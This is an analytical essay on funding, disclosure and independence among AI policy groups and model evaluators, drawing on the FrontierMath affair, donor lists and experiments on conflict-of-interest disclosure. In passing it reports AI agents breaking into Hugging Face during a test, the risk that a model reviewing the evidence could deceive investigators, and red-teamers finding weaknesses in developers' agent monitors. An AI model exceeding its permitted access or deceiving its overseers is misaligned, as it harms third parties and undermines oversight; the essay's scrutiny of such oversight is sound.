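AI researchers have been slower than medical researchers to adopt such a form. Hagendorff and Meding found hardly any conflict-of-interest statements in conference papers up to 2019. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require a funding statement. Authors must name whoever paid for the work and disclose related income from other sources, such as a part-time job at a technology company, over the previous 36 months, the same period the medical editors use.

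NeurIPS authors add the funding statement only after the conference has accepted their paper, so that reviewers cannot use it to guess who wrote the paper. This means that reviewers, unlike readers, cannot allow for a company's involvement when they decide whether to publish the paper. NeurIPS also has nothing like Open Payments for checking what authors disclose.

Many papers on AI policy never go through a conference or a journal. They appear as preprints or on the websites of think tanks and universities, where authors decide what to disclose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reported that one prominent AI policy article had seventeen authors, five of whom had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Casper and colleagues did not pick the article at random, and they were arguing against the use of demands for more evidence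 to delay regulation, so their finding cannot show how often such ties go undisclosed. It does show that well-known researchers can leave them out without anyone stopping them.

In a larger audit from a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) searched public records for earlier funding, collaboration or employment that linked researchers to social media companies. Some of these companies, including Meta and Google, also develop AI. About half of the papers they examined in leading journals had a disclosable tie, and most of those ties went undisclosed. The journals had disclosure rules, so a rule that nobody checks is evidently not enough. An audit of AI policy papers could use the same method, and it should count grants from AI safety donors as well as company money.

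### Is AI money like tobacco money?

In 2020 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They argued that both had funded universities to appear responsible, to influence which questions researchers asked and to find friendly academics. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

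Comparison with the tobacco industry is a serious criticism because of how that industry influenced research. In 1954, US cigarette companies set up a research committee and promised to investigate whether smoking was harmful, while working to keep the question open. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking and found that 29 of the 31 whose authors had tobacco industry ties concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

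The comparison is strongest on how funders influence which questions researchers study. A technology company that funds research on making models less biased, but not on whether to sell them, can steer researchers much as Coca-Cola did in the study of obesity. A foundation that funds research on extinction but little on present harms can do the same. The Abdallas were writing about companies, but this part of their argument applies to any funder large enough to shape a field.

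The tobacco comparison fails on other points. Internal documents released through lawsuits showed that tobacco companies privately accepted dangers they denied in public. No comparable documents show AI developers hiding a settled scientific finding, and the heads of several developers publicly warn that their products could be catastrophic. Research that cleared cigarettes was also bound to be wrong, because cigarettes have no safe use. AI has real benefits, so a favourable company-funded study may well be correct.

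Refusing industry money, the usual response to tobacco funding, also works less well in AI. WHO asks its experts about tobacco ties whatever the subject of the meeting. A university can turn down a cigarette company's grant and still study smoking, because anyone can buy cigarettes. But the most advanced AI models run on their developers' own computers, and some are never released, so a researcher who refuses a developer's money may still need its permission to examine the model.

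## What should organisations that test AI models reveal about their funders?

Developers let a few outside evaluators test their models, often before release. Few people who use the findings could repeat the tests.

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict AI rules, cited METR's experience when it urged the EU to give its inspectors deep access to models. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) cites a blog post by Redwood Research, another nonprofit evaluator.

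Campaigners cite evaluators because evaluators seem impartial. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls METR and Redwood "independent testing organizations". An evaluator is much less useful to campaigners once people doubt its independence. *Independent Evaluations*, from the NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on technology, calls independence crucial to public trust in evaluation results. But an evaluator can be independent of the company it tests and still depend on donors who own part of that company or a rival.

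### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems used as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. The technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

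Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. It asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. In a new version of its paper, also dated 20 December, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

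This acknowledgement named the sponsor but did not tell readers that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen most of the solutions. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and not to discuss the problems by email. Most therefore believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

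Epoch responded by publishing the terms. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model on the benchmark and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Unlike its rivals, OpenAI could therefore run its own models on the problems as often as it liked.

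The holdout set was supposed to let Epoch check OpenAI's scores on problems whose solutions no developer had seen. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch described it on LessWrong as an existing safeguard. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it and could not vouch for OpenAI's 25 per cent score until it had run its own test, though he personally thought the score was genuine. Epoch's official statement also describes the set as unfinished.

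Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to much of the data. According to Epoch's statement, the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch told only some of them, without naming the company. The contract therefore explains why contributors did not hear OpenAI's name, but not why many did not know that an AI company was involved. Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have refused to sign without the right to be open with contributors.

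He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally, but not in writing, not to train its models on the problems. Several people told him to get the promise in writing. One contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by testing each experimental version of a model on them and keeping the changes that raised the score. Contributors who thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous abilities might instead have helped one company develop those abilities faster.

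No critic in the discussion produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. One person who explained the objections still thought FrontierMath did more good than harm, because it informed the public about AI's progress. But even someone who agrees would want to know that the company reporting a record score owned the test.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. The promise on data access matters at least as much as the one on funding, because a company that can see a benchmark's answers has an advantage even if someone else paid for it, while a donor who never sees them has little power over the scores.

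### What evaluators accept, and what they disclose

Epoch AI's *Funders* is now one of the fuller donor lists in AI policy. It names donors who gave at least $70,000, nearly always with the amount. It also names people who gave through donor-advised funds, including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, who gave $600,000 in January 2025. RAND's list leaves some donors who gave through such funds unnamed.

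Because Epoch publishes donation amounts, readers can work out how much it depends on Coefficient Giving. Epoch lists about $47.8 million from Coefficient since 2022, roughly 96 per cent of all donations with a stated amount. Nearly half of that came in a $22.7 million payment in October 2026, which looks like the first third of Coefficient's three-year, $68 million commitment.

Epoch AI lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not what any of them paid. One LessWrong user estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that its FrontierMath benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. An OpenAI fee in that range would be small compared with Coefficient Giving's grants, so publishing the figure would probably make Epoch look more independent of OpenAI.

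Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the shares will gain value in the situations where its work matters most. That makes sense as financial planning, but it gives Epoch a direct interest in the success of an industry whose prospects it measures. Some investment firms also pay for its research. Epoch discloses the holding but not its size. It says it does not lobby or recommend policies. This makes the conflict of interest less serious but does not remove it, because other people use Epoch's figures to argue for policies.

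METR is stricter about what it accepts. It has taken no funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to METR's *Why donate?*. This rules out most of the money that Anthropic's staff have pledged, even if they give it through a donor-advised fund. The rule makes it harder for METR to hire. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has explained that METR must compete with developers for staff, because checking developers' safety arguments requires people who understand how the models are trained.

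METR's published rule covers developers' employees but not their investors. People and foundations have donated to METR on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money. METR also takes grants from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds. A developer's employee could pay into one of these funds without directing the money to METR, and the rule does not specify whether METR would then have to refuse a grant from that fund.

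METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models. The tokens it uses to test a company's model are a bit like the desk a company lends its auditor. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for. It discloses the arrangement, but a yearly total for each company would show how much it relies on the free tokens.

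METR names many of its donors but gives no amounts, and the list ends with "many others". It sorts information, including information about funding, into six levels of confidentiality, the lowest of which is public (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Epoch discloses more about its funding than METR does, although METR has the stricter rule about accepting money.

Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive their developers. In November 2025 Coefficient awarded it $36,566,000, according to TNW. That is more than 12 times the $2.9 million that Redwood spent in 2024, according to tax filings cited in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article. The same filings show that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Nonprofits often record a grant that covers several years as income in the year they receive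 it, so the drop doesn't prove that donors lost interest, but it does show that Redwood relied on few grants.

SaferAI rates AI companies on how well they manage risk. According to the newsletter, Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on technical projects, including the rating method. It also reports that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The newsletter's claims call for some caution, because it puts Coefficient's giving to all causes since 2011 at $336 million, while TNW puts it at about $7 billion since 2014. If the newsletter's account of SaferAI is right, anyone who cites the ratings in a debate about AI law should know that SaferAI's main funder is an investor in Anthropic, one of the rated companies, and that an Anthropic employee advises on the method.

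### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to investigate, and they worked at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms they worked under in unusual detail.

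The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that read most of the evidence for them. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators warned that they could not rule out deception in its analysis.

OpenAI agreed that the investigators could publish the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. So the investigators opened their report by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. This kind of disclosure is useful because readers otherwise cannot tell whether a cut was serious.

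The limits on scope were more important. The investigators could examine what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how good its own investigation was or how it planned to prevent another attack. Legislators deciding whether to regulate OpenAI would probably most want to know about these excluded topics. A campaigner who cites the report as an independent inquiry into the company's conduct claims too much for it.

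Wijk and colleagues also disclosed a pressure that would not appear in a list of donors. METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

METR made a similar admission about a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR offered companies a "silent exit", avoided inviting comparisons between them, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR listed these omissions among the compromises it had made with the companies, although leaving out weak claims is also ordinary editing. Readers can't judge how many of the claims METR would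 have kept if it had not needed the companies' cooperation.

Evaluators have nevertheless gained some freedom to publish. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as auditing. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with too little access for a proper evaluation and no right to tell outsiders what it found.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with evaluators such as METR. Because their complaint is about legal powers, METR could not resolve it by finding different donors.

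### Do the donors' ties protect Anthropic?

Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic, as Tallinn did. Critics therefore suspect that people with ties to one developer are paying for the scrutiny of all developers. TNW, for instance, remarked that a Coefficient grantee had helped carry out the closest thing to an independent audit of OpenAI's worst incident.

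In that case, the donors' ties and the need for access would have had opposite effects. An investigator who wanted to please Anthropic's investors would have been hard on its rival, OpenAI, but the pressure that Wijk and colleagues described would have made them gentler.

The better test is how evaluators treat Anthropic. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee also found new vulnerabilities. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025. This is evidence that evaluators do scrutinise Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that they treat it as harshly as its rivals, because Anthropic agreed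 to these exercises and a company that expects embarrassing results can decline.

SaferAI's record is harder to interpret. The newsletter reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7, yet Anthropic consistently comes first. A critic could cite the ranking as a sign of bias, and a defender could cite the falling score in reply. Anthropic may simply manage risk better than its competitors, though not very well. SaferAI publishes its method, which has 65 criteria, and this answers suspicion better than a promise of independence would, because a sceptical reader can check whether the ratings follow from the method.

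Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends philanthropic funding on the grounds that governments move slowly and developers should not regulate themselves. He also notes that the American and British state institutes that test AI have struggled to keep their staff. These are good reasons for somebody other than a developer to pay, but not for leaving the public to work out the donors' ties to a developer. An evaluator that gets most of its money from Coefficient could easily add a sentence about those ties to each report on Anthropic or one of its rivals.

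### Rules for auditors

Financial auditors take money directly from the companies they check. This arrangement failed badly at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen far more than the audit fee.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Independent directors, rather than managers, now choose a listed company's auditor. The auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must leave the audit after five years. A public board inspects audit firms. Other rules bar people who work on an audit from owning the company's shares and require the company to publish what it pays the auditor for the audit and for other work.

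Under rules like these, an AI evaluator that took a fee might be more independent than one that took no money but needed an invitation. A listed company can replace its auditor but must still be audited, whereas a developer that dislikes METR's findings can stop inviting METR.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund for evaluations. No evaluator would then depend on one company's fee, which would weaken the link between evaluators and the companies whose models they test. But the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund. Competing developers still share an interest in evaluations that are cheap and not too strict, so someone outside the industry would need to choose the evaluators.

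Official guidance for AI evaluators has so far focused on their methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, so that others can judge a test's quality and limits and repeat it where feasible. By that reasoning, an evaluator should also disclose whether a sponsor has access to the test answers or can remove findings, because both affect how far others can trust the results.

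Some legislators want to decide who may do the testing. After the Hugging Face attack, six members of the US House from both parties proposed compulsory security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Accreditation could include tests of independence like those for accountants. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* discusses SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations that California's legislature has advanced.

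The White House has moved faster, through a voluntary agreement. On 3 December 2026 it said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company may have to choose its auditor before either knows what the standards require. An auditor can also be "outside" a developer without being independent of it. For example, a consulting firm might earn most of its income from the developer, or its partners might own the developer's shares.

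## Does disclosure change how advisers behave and what audiences believe?

Rules for doctors, expert panels and auditors usually combine disclosure with other safeguards, but for AI think tanks and evaluators, disclosure is often the only one. For about twenty years, experimenters have tested how disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest affects whether people trust the adviser, whether they believe or follow the advice, and how accurate their own judgements are. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but people can trust an adviser less after a disclosure and still end up with a worse answer.

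### Guessing the value of coins in a jar

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full figures. The 147 participants, all Carnegie Mellon students, acted as either advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

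Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the jar's true value, which averaged $18.16. Half of the estimators with conflicted advisers saw a note in bold type, just below the advice, explaining how the adviser earned money, and the other half saw no note.

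| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between guess and suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
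| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4, on top of the increase the conflict had already caused. Estimators became warier and discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but this was not enough to offset the extra $4, so their guesses still rose. The guesses also became more scattered, probably because estimators disagreed about how much to discount the advice. The average error grew by about 30 per cent. Estimators earned about a fifth less than when the conflict was hidden, and advisers earned about a quarter more.

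The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the increase in wariness missed it by more. With only 20 to 30 people in each role and group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

It also had a flaw, because nearly everyone tended to underestimate how much the jars held, so inflated advice sometimes brought guesses closer to the truth by accident. This is why a hidden conflict seems to do estimators no harm in the table. Cain and colleagues therefore also measured errors against what advisers without a conflict privately thought the jars held. By that measure, the average error was $3.41 without a conflict, $4.52 with a hidden one and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

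A second study avoided the problem by using houses near the university, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. It had 261 participants, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict suggested $236,137 if it was hidden and $255,394 if they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Estimators now discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate. Even so, disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

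### Why advisers exaggerate more and listeners discount too little

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons advisers might exaggerate more after a disclosure. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate (strategic exaggeration). Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing).

Suppose an industry analyst privately thinks a testing rule would cost developers $20 million a year but writes $30 million. This is strategic exaggeration if the analyst expects legislators to see the funder's name and discount the estimate by a third. It is moral licensing if the analyst feels free to inflate the estimate because legislators have seen the name and can look after themselves. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same authors, examined both mechanisms and found that disclosure backfired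 when listeners did not discount enough to cancel the extra bias.

Listeners find it hard to discount a conflicted adviser's advice correctly for several reasons. They do not know how far a particular adviser has given in to temptation. Most people also think of conflicts of interest as a cause of deliberate lying, although much of the resulting bias is unconscious, so they underestimate how biased a sincere adviser can be. And people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just read, which psychologists call anchoring.

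Warnings do little against anchoring. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from a person who wanted their answer to be artificially high or low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

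More precise warnings may not help much either. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated the estimators' half of the coin experiment online, using photographs of jars and advice based on the original study's averages. He told some people that advisers with this conflict suggested $7.68 too much on average. Anyone who subtracted that amount would, on average, have had the same advice as people with an unbiased adviser. But the average error was $6.95 with this information and $6.49 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

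The average does not show how differently participants responded. Some did the subtraction, while others decided the advice was worthless and ignored it, which was a mistake because the advisers knew much more than they did. The share who did at least as well as a typical person with an unbiased adviser rose from 11 to 21 per cent. Detailed disclosure may therefore help readers who know how to use it and harm others.

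Robertson also tried putting the disclosure before the advice. On the first jar, this cut the average error from $5.63 to $4.57, presumably because people read the number more sceptically. Across all six jars, the order made no clear difference.

### The pressure to follow a self-interested adviser

Listeners can also follow advice they do not believe. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) paired 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh. In each pair, one stranger advised the other, the "chooser", on which of two lotteries to enter. The prizes were small, such as gift cards and chocolate bars. One lottery was plainly better, and 98 per cent of people in an earlier test had preferred it. Choosers could read both prize lists, so they did not depend on the adviser for information.

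In one experiment, some advisers could win a prize only if the chooser took the worse lottery. When they disclosed this, 76 per cent of choosers took it, compared with 42 per cent when they did not. Choosers who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they also felt more uncomfortable about refusing. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar, because rejecting the advice feels like refusing a request for help once both people know that the adviser stands to gain.

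The effect persisted in a second experiment with better prizes. With a top prize worth $50, disclosure raised the share of choosers who took the worse lottery from 30 to 75 per cent. The effect also persisted when advisers had some information that choosers lacked.

How choosers learned about the conflict made a large difference. When the adviser disclosed it in person, 75 per cent took the worse lottery, compared with 53 per cent when the organisers disclosed it in a written note. In a later experiment, the share fell from 77 to 43 per cent if the note also said that the adviser did not know the chooser had been told. Choosing in private reduced the pressure but did not remove it. After the adviser had left, 42 per cent of choosers who had heard a disclosure took the worse lottery, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. Some of the remaining pressure may be because advisers would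 still learn the choice later from whether they received a voucher.

There was also a sign of moral licensing. In the first experiment, advisers whose choosers took the worse lottery could then pick either lottery for themselves. Nearly all of these advisers had recommended the worse one, but 62 per cent of those who had disclosed their conflict picked the better one, compared with 33 per cent of those who had hidden it. Those who had hidden the conflict may have wanted to convince themselves that their advice was honest, while disclosure seems to have made that unnecessary. A second experiment found a weaker difference, which could have been due to chance.

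People may also worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports evidence of this worry from three experiments with medical scenarios and one field experiment. A patient whose doctor has disclosed a financial interest may hesitate to decline the treatment, because the doctor could take it as a sign of distrust.

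### When advisers can avoid the conflict

In all of these experiments, the organisers imposed the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can refuse it. Advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid. The people they advised could see only a small corner of the grid and had to guess the number. Conflicted advisers earned more if the guess was much too high.

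Disclosure again made advice worse when 97 advisers could not avoid this conflict of interest. Their advice was 29 dots too high on average if the conflict was hidden and 92 too high if they had to disclose it. Another 101 advisers could choose between the conflict and an arrangement that rewarded accuracy. Of those who would not have to disclose their choice, 63 per cent chose the conflict, compared with 33 per cent of those who would. Disclosure improved this group's advice, reducing the average overestimate from 62 dots to 8, and raised the share of people who guessed within ten dots of the truth from 14 to 35 per cent.

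Most advisers who refused the conflict of interest gave ethical reasons. Refusing cost advisers money, as those who refused earned $1.79 on average and those who accepted earned $3.33. The result supports the idea that disclosure can deter people from forming ties, even if their audience does not know how to adjust for those ties.

A third study, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. Without disclosure, 39 per cent of the advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16 per cent when disclosure was compulsory and 24 per cent when it was voluntary. When disclosure was voluntary, everyone who refused the conflict chose to disclose that they had done so. But people in the experiment learned if their adviser had chosen not to disclose. Readers of a policy brief rarely get such a notice when a funding statement is missing, so voluntary disclosure may work less well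 outside the laboratory.

Evidence from medicine is also less encouraging. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which reviews some of the field studies, reports that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for several types of drug, including cheap generics. The federal law on companies' payments to doctors had little effect on the average payment, but led companies to pay more to fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

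Sah and Loewenstein expected disclosure to deter large gifts more than small ones, arguing that a paid holiday looks much worse than a free pen. The payment data suggest instead that publicity can discourage small gifts while leaving large ones in place. People who already have large financial ties may have more to lose by giving them up, or may care less about what others think.

Advisers can also keep a conflict of interest and avoid having to disclose it. Cain's dissertation concludes that disclosure rules can lead advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure, even when doing so is costly. Political donors can easily avoid disclosure by giving to a super PAC through a 501(c)(4).

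### What doctors and peer reviewers do with a disclosure

Professional readers should be better than students at using information about funding. For *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. Each doctor read summaries of trials of three fictional drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what its summary disclosed about funding.

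The doctors noticed which trials were more rigorous, but they also considered trials funded by drug companies less rigorous, had less confidence in them and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, according to NEJM. They marked down company-funded trials by a similar amount whether the trials were strong or weak, Aaron Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012).

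According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, this troubled Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought that a trial's rigour, not its funding disclosure, should be a primary basis for judging it. But the doctors' scepticism may have been reasonable. The Cochrane review found that differences in quality do not explain why company-sponsored trials report favourable results more often, so some discount may make sense even for a rigorous trial. Because the drugs in the experiment were fictional, it cannot show whether the doctors chose the right discount.

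The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out. That may have made them pay more attention to the sponsor than they would at work. Other studies of doctors found less effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a fictional trial about the same whether or not they saw that a company had funded it, despite the attitudes they expressed towards the drug industry. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. In an experiment by Silverman and colleagues, which Robertson describes, disclosed conflicts did not significantly change doctors' willingness to prescribe a new drug.

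*The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John et al., 2019) reports the most realistic test, which randomly assigned reviewers at the Annals of Emergency Medicine to see authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures or not. The experiment ran for more than three and a half years and covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers, according to the Chinese science news site 科学网 (2019). On a 1-to-5 scale, reviewers gave an average score of 2.74 when they saw the disclosures and 2.70 when they did not. For papers whose authors had a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. Neither difference was significant.

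The reviewers considered conflicts of interest important and believed they could correct for them. Yet when asked what score they would have given in the other group, they barely changed their answers. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that reviewers had no clear guidance on how a conflict should affect a score. A reviewer who can read the full methods may also need the disclosure less than a doctor who sees only a summary. But the trial does not support the idea that experts automatically make good use of a disclosure.

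### A second opinion

Disclosure becomes more useful when people can also consult someone else. In Robertson's experiment, people with one biased adviser did worse if they learned of the conflict, partly because he based their advice on what advisers had suggested under disclosure in the original study. When people also had an unbiased adviser, those who learned of the conflict did better.

| Advice received | Average error |
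|---|---|
| None | $9.76 |
| One biased adviser, conflict disclosed | $6.49 |
| One biased adviser, conflict not disclosed | $4.85 |
| One biased and one unbiased adviser, nothing disclosed | $3.97 |
| One biased and one unbiased adviser, interests disclosed | $2.75 |

People could tell from the disclosures which adviser to rely on, which is much easier than working out how many dollars to subtract. Cain and colleagues similarly found in 2011 that presenting biased and unbiased advice side by side helped people discount the biased advice. In Robertson's experiment, though, people received the second opinion automatically and for free. Outside the experiment, somebody has to pay for unbiased advice, and people who need it may not realise that they do.

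The table also shows that biased advice was much better than none, but in this task the advisers knew far more than the estimators and were only moderately biased. If the bias were larger or the estimators better informed, they might do better without advice.

Robertson also tested disclosures attached to good advice. The average error was $3.56 when people learned that an unbiased adviser's interests matched their own, $4.71 when they learned nothing about the adviser's interests, and $4.77 when they read that the adviser had a conflict. He treats the increase from $3.56 to $4.77 as a harm of disclosure. But the error was almost as large when people learned nothing, which suggests that they were already suspicious and that a credible statement of no conflict reassured them.

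### Being trusted and deserving trust

Audiences may trust unreliable advisers and distrust reliable ones. Good disclosure should raise trust in reliable advisers and lower it in unreliable ones, but it is hard to tell from average trust whether this has happened.

The third study by Sah and Loewenstein shows the difference well. This table compares advisers who accepted the conflict with those who refused it, both when disclosure was absent and when it was compulsory.

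| Disclosure | Adviser's choice | Trust in the advice, out of 5 | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refused the conflict | 3.51 | 1 dot |
| None | Accepted it | 3.34 | 144 dots |
| Compulsory | Refused the conflict | 3.91 | 0 dots |
| Compulsory | Accepted it | 2.86 | 146 dots |

Without disclosure, people trusted advisers who gave very misleading advice about as much as those who gave accurate advice. With disclosure, their trust matched the quality of the advice much more closely.

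Other disclosures raise trust without improving the advice. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive. A tie to a company may suggest that the writer knows the industry well. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. Sah's 2023 review, *The paradox of disclosure*, describes both this effect and a contrasting one, in which disclosure lowers trust but people feel pressure to comply and follow the advice more.

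An AI policy group could publish its donors, gain a reputation for openness and still produce biased work. Another group could lose readers by disclosing a donor who had no effect on its conclusions. To distinguish these cases from a real improvement, surveys would need to test whether disclosure made readers better at telling sound claims from unsound ones, not only whether it increased their trust in the organisation.

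### How much applies to AI policy?

None of the experiments described here involved AI policy, a think tank or a legislature, so any lesson for those settings depends on how closely they resemble the experiments.

Unlike the estimators in the jar experiment, congressional staff usually hear from several sources, and Robertson's results suggest that disclosure would help them decide whom to rely on. But he paired a biased adviser with an unbiased one, whereas an aide working on an AI bill may hear from a developer's lobbyist and a think tank whose main donor has invested in a rival developer. Hearing from advisers with opposing biases can show the aide what is in dispute, but not who is right. When advisers agree, they may have the same funder, and an aide who knows this can avoid treating their agreement as independent confirmation.

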